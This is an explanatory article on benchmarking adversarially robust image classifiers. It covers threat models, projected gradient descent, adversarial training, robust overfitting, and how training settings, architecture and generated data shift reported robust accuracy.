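# Fair benchmarking of adversarially robust deep learning: shared training frameworks and the reproducibility of robust accuracy

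## What robust accuracy is and how a figure for it is produced

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "panda" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, and researchers usually rate them by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how a model performs when someone alters the images on purpose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a change a person can hardly see can make a network mislabel an image if the change is chosen to increase the network's error. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. The usual measure of how well a model withstands such changes is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still labels correctly after an attack has altered them within a set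 limit. Papers that propose a defence report robust accuracy, and readers rank defences by it, but the figure also depends on many choices unrelated to the defence, which fair benchmarking tries to hold fixed.

Tiny changes to an image can have large effects because it has so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* using a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n even though each input still changes by only ε. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Moving each by 8/255 of its range, about 3%, shifts the sum by about 96m.

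Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so it is no substitute for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and these networks still mislabelled 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

### Threat models and budgets

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim or any experiment could. In most work on image classifiers, the attacker wants any wrong label and knows everything about the model, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). The attacker may add any change δ to the image x if the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

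Two measures of size are common. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses budgets from the literature. The table lists four of its tracks and the scores of the most robust model on each, as Bunzel recorded them in *VanillaBench* (2026). CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

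| Test set | Norm | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The budgets assume pixel values between 0 and 1, so 8/255 means eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Some papers write the same limit as ε = 8, and others round it to 0.031. The two norms allow different kinds of change. Under ℓ∞ at 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, compared with the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Under ℓ2 at 0.5, the attacker could change a single value by half its range. Robust accuracies from different rows of the table are therefore not comparable, even on the same images.

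Real attackers need not stay within either limit. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models highly limited, but defend them because they are precise enough to test and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. Passing such a test does not show that a model would withstand those realistic attacks.

### The worst case, and why an attack only bounds it

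Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to image x, and let y be the correct one. Over n test images, robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;x_i+\delta\in[0,1]^d}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, an image counts as wrong if any change within the budget produces a wrong label. Leaving the image unchanged is also allowed, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the shortfall from 100% into natural error (images that the model gets wrong even when unchanged) and boundary error (images that it gets right but that lie within ε of an input that it labels differently). For the leading CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞, these are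 6.4% and about 18.3%.

Nobody can compute the minimum exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

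Researchers therefore run an attack, which is a search for a harmful δ. If the search succeeds, the image is certainly vulnerable. If it fails, either no harmful change exists or the attack missed one, and the evaluation counts the image as correct in both cases. The measured figure is thus an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the images tested. A weak attack, too few steps or a bug that stops the search early can only raise the figure, as long as the attack stays within the budget. If a bug lets the attack exceed the budget, the figure is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Certification methods instead prove that no harmful change exists for certain images, which gives a lower bound, often far below the true figure.

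In extreme cases, measured robust accuracy can be far above the true value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give all these grey images the same label, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of images in the most common class.

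### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks use the model's own gradients. The training loss L is a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and its gradient with respect to the image shows which way to change each pixel to raise L. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size ε in that direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed, and the method does not search for the best change available.

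Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects the result after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the result to the nearest point the threat model allows. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. "PGD-20" means PGD with twenty steps.

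Take an "image" of three pixel values on the 0–255 scale, x = (120, 5, 200), with ε = 8 under ℓ∞ and α = 4. Suppose the search has reached (126, 1, 197) and the gradient there is (0.3, −0.02, 0.9). Only the signs matter, so the step adds (4, −4, 4) and gives (130, −3, 201). The projection then treats each value separately:

- The first may lie between 112 and 128, so 130 becomes 128.
- The second may fall to −3 under the budget, but no pixel can be darker than 0, so it becomes 0.
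- The third may lie between 192 and 208, so 201 stands.

The next iterate is (128, 0, 201). The change from the original, (10, −8, 1), has length 12.8, so under an ℓ2 budget of 8 the projection would instead multiply the whole change by 0.62. An ℓ2 attack would also step along the gradient itself instead of using only the signs of its entries.

The number and size of the steps matter a good deal. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy at ε = 8/255, and its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. All three figures are valid upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, but only the lowest is of much use. Zhang and colleagues found a wider spread for a network with 84.92% clean accuracy, measuring 81.58% under an older attack based on the L-BFGS optimiser, 61.38% under DeepFool and 56.61% under PGD with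 20 steps. Increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy only to 56.43%.

PGD can reach that plateau and still miss harmful changes to an image. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which proved too hopeful as a general rule. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the usual loss. In one CIFAR-10 model, the raw output scores were so large that the computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel, which left PGD without a useful gradient to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, restored the gradient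 and lowered the measured robustness. The original failure is an example of gradient masking, in which harmful changes still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

A weak attack also inflates some models' figures more than others. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared adversarially trained networks under PGD-10 and AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. LIET, a method designed to train with less compute, scored 56.69% under PGD-10, against 55.05% for standard adversarial training with weight averaging (evaluating a running average of the weights). Under AutoAttack, LIET scored lower, at 49.99% against 50.49%.

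### Training against the attack

Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the learning process. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Each training step first approximates the attacker's inner maximum by running PGD on a batch of images against the current weights. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which is the trainer's outer minimization. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for the outer problem, which justifies this update. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds the inner maximum only approximately, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily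 in their experiments. Training with a weaker inner attack can fail. At large ε, the networks they trained on FGSM examples fitted those examples but had no robustness to PGD. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with PGD is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues derived the TRADES method from their split of the error. TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by 1/λ, to the loss on the clean image. The penalty measures the difference between the model's outputs on the clean image and on an attacked copy. Increasing the weight from 1 to 6 lowered their CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised its robust accuracy under the PGD-20 attack from 49.14% to 56.61%.

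### The stages behind a published figure

Researchers make choices at seven stages before they report a robust accuracy. Pan and Yao fix nearly all of these choices in advance, and their settings for CIFAR-10 give an idea of how many there are.

| Stage | Setting |
|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 training images only, 1,000 of them held out for validation |
| Architecture | ResNet-18 |
| Training recipe | SGD optimiser, learning rate 0.1, weight decay 0.0005, 100 epochs, batches of 128, random crops and flips, label smoothing, weight averaging |
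| Checkpoint | The saved weights with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images |
| Attack | PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack, and one supplementary attack |
| Attack code | One evaluation routine for all methods |
| Test sample | The full test set |

The last row comes from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which applies the same protocol to a new method and describes most of these stages in a single sentence. Attack code has its own row because public libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the originals, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating the Evaluators*.

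A model's true robust accuracy depends on the choices made in producing it, from the training data to the checkpoint. The attack, its code and the test sample affect only the estimate of that accuracy. A published gap between two defences can therefore come from how the models were produced or how they were tested. Pan and Yao complain mainly about differences in how the models were produced. Leaderboard entries vary in architecture, training settings and use of extra images, with some trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, so nobody can tell how much of a gain comes from the training method.

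### Three senses of reproducing a result

"Reproducible" has several meanings in machine learning, and the vocabulary is not settled. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) uses "robust" for work that holds up under a different analysis of the same data, a sense unrelated to attacks. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) distinguish between reproducing methods (the original code gives the same results), results (a reimplementation gives statistically similar values) and inferences (a different experimental setup supports the same conclusion). These correspond roughly to three practical tasks for robust accuracy.

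The easiest way to reproduce a robust accuracy figure is to download a released checkpoint, run the attack and get the published number. This confirms that the weights and the evaluation script match the paper, but not that the number is right. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues warn in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) that rerunning the same code on the same data can repeat the same error. If the attack is weak, rerunning it will produce the same inflated figure. When Croce and Hein ran stronger attacks on more than 50 published models, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one.

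Retraining is harder, because someone has to follow the recipe from the beginning, with new random numbers and perhaps new code, and see whether the resulting model scores about the same. How close the scores should be depends on how much the method's results vary between runs. Over three runs in Pan and Yao's benchmark, standard adversarial training with weight averaging had a standard deviation of 0.15 points under AutoAttack, while a single-step method called ELLE averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, too large for any single figure to serve as a target.

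A fair comparison shows whether one method beats another when everything else is equal. Two papers can each pass both earlier tests and still not support a ranking. Pan and Yao list standard adversarial training twice, at 44.33% under AutoAttack without weight averaging and at 50.49% with it. LIET's 49.99% is 5.66 points above the first figure but half a point below the second.

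## How training settings change robust accuracy

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) reported in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that plain adversarial training with PGD (PGD-AT) does as well as nearly every later method, including TRADES, if training stops at the right moment. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the TRADES code also stops early, one epoch after it lowers the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), so early stopping could not explain how PGD-AT had caught up. Rice and colleagues also obtained much higher scores for PGD-AT than Mądry and colleagues had reported, even without early stopping.

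Pang and colleagues looked for an answer in the code and found three differences that have nothing to do with the two methods.

| Setting | TRADES code | Code of Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Starting point of the training attack | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise within the budget |
| Batch normalisation during the training attack | Eval mode | Train mode |

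Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using a mean and variance. These come from the current batch in train mode and from stored running averages in eval mode.

Pang and colleagues estimate that the two sets of settings can differ by about 5 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Weight decay seems to account for most of this difference. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 4.5 points under PGD-10 and 3.5 under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers. Switching the batch normalisation mode changed either result by less than 0.6 points. None of their experiments isolates the effect of the attack's starting point.

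They also retrained TRADES on WRN-34-10 under different settings, which allows a fairer comparison of the two methods. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Weight decay | Batch normalisation | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | Train | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0002 | Eval | not reported | 51.54% |
| 0.0005 | Train | 52.19% | 53.83% |
| 0.0005 | Eval | 51.93% | 53.80% |

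TRADES leads PGD-AT by 1.6 to 2.2 points when both use the same settings, but PGD-AT with the settings of Rice and colleagues (52.19%) beats TRADES with its original settings (51.54%). Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found a smaller lead for TRADES in a separate codebase, with early stopping for both methods. On WRN-28-10, TRADES scored 51.91% and PGD-AT averaged 50.80% over ten runs (standard deviation 0.23). TRADES therefore seems to have a real advantage, but it is smaller than the effect of the weight decay setting.

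### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues showed that training for longer can lower robust accuracy in adversarial training. In ordinary deep learning, test performance tends to keep improving, so people usually train for as long as they can. The team trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images was still decreasing. They named this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. The final figures below are averages over the last five epochs.

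| Dataset (ℓ∞ budget) | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers (8/255) | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet result is the least certain because it comes from further training of a released model, and robust accuracy varied widely over the last epochs (a standard deviation of 8.9 points). On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% between the best checkpoint and the end of training, so a researcher who tracked only clean accuracy would have missed the drop in robust accuracy.

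TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran its code to completion, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. A paper that reports the peak for a new method and the final value for PGD-AT will show a large gain even if the new method contributes nothing. Researchers can choose a checkpoint near the peak without using the test set. For a smaller network, one chosen using 1,000 held-out training images was within 0.2 points of the best.

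Other remedies for overfitting worked less well than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried cutout, which masks a random patch of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. Trained to the end, the smaller network reached 51.2% robust accuracy with cutout and 50.9% with mixup, compared with 53.1% for early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules also led to overfitting, and robust accuracy peaked lower than it did after a sudden cut in the learning rate. Gowal and colleagues also found that a smooth schedule did worse under stronger attacks, with 47.49% for a cosine schedule and 50.80% for the stepped one.

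Weight averaging makes robust accuracy less sensitive to when training stops. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, the averaged weights stayed near their best robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, and the final robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to as much as 52.31%. Rice and colleagues concluded that neither classical statistics nor modern deep learning theory fully explains robust overfitting.

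### Changing one setting at a time

Pang and colleagues then measured how individual settings affect PGD-AT. They trained all their models on CIFAR-10 without extra data, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used two main architectures, the small ResNet-18 and the much larger WRN-34-10, and evaluated the models with PGD-10 (five restarts) and AutoAttack.

The default recipe, which was close to that of Rice and colleagues, used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128 images, weight decay of 0.0005, batch normalisation in train mode and no label smoothing. Training lasted 110 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 105, and the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy was kept. On WRN-34-10, this recipe gave 86.07% clean accuracy, 56.60% under PGD-10 and 52.19% under AutoAttack. The next table shows the change in percentage points when one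 setting differs from the default.

| Change to the default (WRN-34-10) | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.0001 | −0.20 | −7.15 | −5.76 |
| Weight decay 0.0002 | +0.07 | −4.52 | −3.47 |
| AdamW optimiser | −5.35 | −6.28 | −6.40 |
| Adam optimiser | −5.07 | −4.06 | −5.67 |
| Batch of 512, same learning rate | +0.22 | −6.43 | not reported |
| Batch of 512, learning rate scaled up | +0.40 | −1.11 | not reported |
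| Training attack stopped early | +2.74 | −0.19 | −2.38 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Softplus activation | +0.53 | −0.16 | +0.51 |
| Batch normalisation in eval mode | +1.31 | −0.56 | −0.26 |
| Learning-rate warm-up, 10 epochs | +0.28 | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| Warm-up of ε, 10 epochs | +0.59 | −0.35 | −0.31 |

Most of these figures come without a measure of spread. Pang and colleagues repeated only the training of their final TRADES model. Over five runs, its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points at ε = 8/255 and 0.24 points at ε = 0.031. Differences of two or three tenths of a point, such as those for the two kinds of warm-up, could easily be noise.

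### Weight decay

Each update with weight decay λ and learning rate η changes the weights w to

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,(\nabla_w L+\lambda w)$$

The first term in the bracket fits the attacked training images, and the second pulls the weights towards zero. Pang and colleagues found that λ barely affected clean accuracy, so a poor value is hard to notice. The effect of more than 7 points was measured with PGD-10. Under AutoAttack it is 5.8 points, which is still much more than most new methods add.

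Robust overfitting is part of the explanation, because networks with a smaller λ learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. Pang and colleagues tested whether overfitting explained the whole difference by cutting the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, before the networks with small λ had started to overfit. These networks matched the default's clean accuracy but were still less robust. In plots of the decision boundary around test images, the network with λ = 0.0005 had wider margins between the images and the region of wrong labels, which suggests another reason for the difference.

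Too much weight decay also hurts. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) trained WRN-28-10 with a range of weight decay values. Small values led to robust overfitting, while large values kept the network from fitting even the training images. Their best fixed value for CIFAR-10 was 0.00089.

Gowal and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied much less with weight decay. Their WRN-28-10 scored 45.74% with no weight decay, 50.72% at 0.0001, 50.80% at 0.0005 and 47.61% at 0.005. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added less than 0.1 points, compared with 5.8 points under AutoAttack in the other study. Neither group explains the disagreement. The two studies differ in network depth, training length and code, and Gowal and colleagues trained each model twice and kept the one that did better on held-out images. Both studies support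 0.0005 as a sensible default for CIFAR-10, but how much a lower value reduces accuracy seems to depend on the other training settings.

Results for kinds of adversarial training that use less compute support the same conclusion. Pang and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 in FastAT, which uses single-step attacks, and in FreeAT, which reuses gradient computations. AutoAttack accuracy rose by only 1.1 points for FastAT and 1.4 points for FreeAT. These runs lasted 15 and 24 epochs, respectively, which may have left little time for overfitting.

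### Batch size and optimiser

Larger batches lower robust accuracy mostly because the learning rate is not raised to match. With a fixed number of epochs, batches of 512 allow a quarter as many updates as batches of 128. If the learning rate stays at 0.1, the larger batch size lowers WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD-10 by 6.4 points. Following the linear scaling rule and multiplying the learning rate by four as well reduces the drop to 1.1 points. For ResNet-18, the drops are 2.9 points without scaling and 0.2 points with it.

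The best batch size varies between setups. Gowal and colleagues also scaled the learning rate with batch size and got their best robust accuracy, 51.68%, at a batch size of 512, compared with 50.80% at 128. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille (*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, 2019) gained about 1 point by reducing the batch size from 4,096 to 1,024 or 2,048.

Among optimisers, the variants of SGD were within about half a point of one another under AutoAttack, while Adam and AdamW, which rescale each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, did far worse. On WRN-34-10 they also lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points, so poor training overall may explain part of the loss in robust accuracy. It cannot explain all of it, because ResNet-18 trained with Adam had slightly higher clean accuracy than with SGD and still lost 4.5 points under AutoAttack. Pang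 and colleagues report only one learning rate for Adam and AdamW, however, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

More recent work still puts AdamW behind SGD on convolutional networks. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared both with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across directions. These are their robust accuracies for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255:

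| Optimiser | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 45.81% | 41.73% |
| Muon | 43.86% | 43.68% |
| AdamW | 39.64% | 38.63% |

Whether SGD or Muon ranks higher depends on the stopping rule. SGD's robust accuracy is 2 points higher than Muon's at the best checkpoint but 2 points lower at the last, because Muon hardly overfits in this setting.

Yan and colleagues propose a mechanism based on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. The product of these norms across layers limits how far a small change to an image can move the output. Muon caps the size of each update in this norm, whereas adaptive optimisers often let the norms grow unstably. The limit on the output is too loose to guarantee robustness, and Yan and colleagues offer the mechanism only as a possible explanation.

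### Settings with small effects

Label smoothing gives a small gain in robust accuracy at best. It trains the network towards a slightly less confident target, for example by moving a fifth of the probability from the correct class and spreading it over all classes. Pang and colleagues found that moderate smoothing added 0.7 to 0.8 points under AutoAttack on both architectures. Because smoothing can cause gradient masking, they also ran PGD with 1,000 steps and ten restarts on ResNet-18, where smoothing of 0.2 still added 0.4 to 0.6 points, depending on the attack's loss. Gowal and colleagues saw no clear pattern. Smoothing values from 0.01 to 0.2 gave between 50.26% and 51.25%, compared with 50.80% for no smoothing.

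The activation function also matters less than early results on ImageNet suggested. Softplus, a smooth version of the usual ReLU, raised the PGD-10 accuracy of ResNet-18 from 53.58% to 54.30%. On WRN-34-10, it slightly lowered PGD-10 accuracy but raised AutoAttack accuracy by half a percentage point. Pang and colleagues concluded that smoothness helps small networks more than large ones.

Pang and colleagues trained networks using tanh and three relatives of the ELU function with a tenth of the default weight decay, because those networks did much worse with the default. Their poor results are harder to interpret because both the activation function and the weight decay differ from the ReLU baseline. Gowal and colleagues found a modest gain for only one smooth function, SiLU (51.40% compared with 50.80%), and called ReLU a good choice overall.

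The batch normalisation mode used when crafting training attacks mainly affects clean accuracy. Across six architectures, eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points over train mode and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction. In train mode, every intermediate step of the attack updates the stored averages, so the statistics the network uses at test time are partly computed from unfinished adversarial examples. Pang and colleagues therefore recommend eval mode.

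### When PGD-10 hides a loss

Some methods stop the training attack soon after it has fooled the network, instead of always running every step. Pang and colleagues tested a version that allows the attack a few extra steps after its first success and increases that allowance twice during training. With the increases at epochs 60 and 100, clean accuracy on WRN-34-10 rose from 86.07% to 88.81% and PGD-10 accuracy barely changed, from 56.60% to 56.41%, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 52.19% to 49.81%. A paper that reported only clean and PGD-10 accuracy could present this as a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness. All three versions they tried lost between 1.9 and 2.8 points under AutoAttack on both architectures.

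Training with weaker attacks seems to raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues trained with four attack steps instead of ten, clean accuracy was 3.1 points higher and robust accuracy was 2.9 points lower.

They found a similar problem with the loss that the training attack maximizes. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class raised accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 53.87% to 54.72%, but lowered it from 50.80% to 48.79% under their stronger set of attacks. Tuning training settings against a weak attack can therefore make the network less robust.

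### Why released checkpoints mislead

Large effects from training settings would matter less if everyone used the same ones. Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10, from the papers or from the code, and found little agreement:

- Weight decay was 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.
- Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs.
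- Batches held between 32 and 256 images.
- Only two methods, TRADES and the PGD-AT of Rice and colleagues, stopped training early.

Differences between released checkpoints can reflect these settings as well as the methods. The settings could easily decide the order on the AutoAttack leaderboard of the time, where four leading entries without extra data were within 0.9 points of each other, at 52.84% to 53.74%. Raising the weight decay of TRADES from 0.0002 to 0.0005 on WRN-34-10 increased robust accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points. With the higher weight decay and a larger network, WRN-34-20, TRADES reached 54.39%, above all four entries.

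Differences in training settings can make a weak method look like an improvement or hide the benefit of a good one. For example, TRADES seemed to offer no benefit over early-stopped PGD-AT when it was trained with poor settings.

A baseline can be weak even after its weight decay has been tuned. Ghiasi and colleagues proposed a rule that adjusts weight decay at every step to keep it in proportion to the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the rule raised the AutoAttack accuracy of WRN-28-10 to 50.03%, from 45.19% with the best fixed value in their own search. But Gowal and colleagues had already reached 50.80% with the same architecture, using plain PGD-AT and a fixed weight decay, under attacks of about the same strength.

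The two recipes differ in several ways. Ghiasi and colleagues used a weaker training attack, 10% fewer training images, and the cosine schedule, which did 3.3 points worse in tests by Gowal and colleagues. The adaptive rule clearly helps within their recipe, and it also gave higher clean accuracy (87.08% compared with 84.85%). It is less clear how much of the gain would remain in a stronger recipe.

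Retraining every method under one recipe removes these differences, but it can understate a method's robust accuracy. When Pang and colleagues trained TRADES on WRN-34-10 with its original weight decay and batch normalisation mode, they got 51.85% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031, 1.2 points below the released checkpoint's 53.08%.

### Other datasets and architectures

Pang and colleagues warned that their conclusions, all from CIFAR-10, might not hold for other datasets or training methods. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues had already found, in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019), that robustness depends on a few key settings in such a complicated way that no single choice works well everywhere.

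Experiments with weight decay support this. Ghiasi and colleagues searched for the best fixed weight decay on six datasets, using WRN-28-10 for three and ResNet-18 for the other three.

| Dataset | Architecture | Best fixed weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.0000005 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 0.0005 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 0.00089 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | ResNet-18 | 0.00089 |
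| Tiny ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 0.00211 |
| Flowers | ResNet-18 | 0.005 |

The best values span four orders of magnitude. The usual 0.0005 is reasonable for the two CIFAR datasets but, by this measure, a thousand times too high for SVHN.

A change of architecture can matter even more. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, and they are usually trained with heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and the AdamW optimiser. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, applied this recipe to adversarial training on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. The transformer XCiT-S scored 28.70% under AutoAttack, compared with 35.51% for a ResNet-50 from earlier work. With ordinary training, XCiT-S beats ResNet-50 by 6 points, so transformers seemed unsuited to adversarial training.

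Debenedetti and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four heavy augmentations on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. No combination did better than using none of them, which beat using all four by 3.84 points. They dropped the augmentations, raised weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5, and increased ε gradually at the start of training. These changes to the training recipe alone raised XCiT-S's robust accuracy on the full dataset by 13.1 points, to about 41.8%.

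Heavy augmentation also hurts convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, RandAugment lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points. Pang and colleagues found that warming up ε made no visible difference for convolutional networks, but this warmup became part of the training recipe for transformers.

For CIFAR-10, the baseline of Pang and colleagues has held up reasonably well. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) reports a new hyperparameter search that again selected weight decay of 0.0005, batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1. Training length is less settled. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses the 110-epoch schedule of Pang and colleagues in one part of its experiments, but 200 epochs when comparing against rival methods, because 200 is their default.

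## How architecture and extra data change robust accuracy

The biggest gaps on public leaderboards come from network size and training images. In the model list of Croce and colleagues' RobustBench software, CIFAR-10 entries range from 41.44% to 73.71% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, excluding an undefended model that scores zero. The list gives each entry's architecture but has no column for extra training images, so readers must look those up before comparing two entries.

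Extra images are either real or generated. For CIFAR-10, the real ones usually came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that its makers withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced them with images from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. They trained the diffusion model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, used the classifier to label the generated images, and ran adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated images.

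Their results separate the effect of the network from the effect of the data. In the name of a wide residual network (WRN), the first number is the depth and the second is the width. WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters and WRN-70-16 has 267 million.

| Extra images | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.64% | 54.44% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated | not reported | 60.73% | 63.58% |
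| 100 million generated | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |

Going from the smallest network to the largest adds 6.5 points of robust accuracy without generated images and 7.6 points with 100 million of them. Adding the 100 million images raises robust accuracy by 7.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the network. The two effects are nearly additive, with a combined gain of 15.5 points. A ResNet-18 trained with generated images has higher robust accuracy than a WRN-70-16 trained without them.

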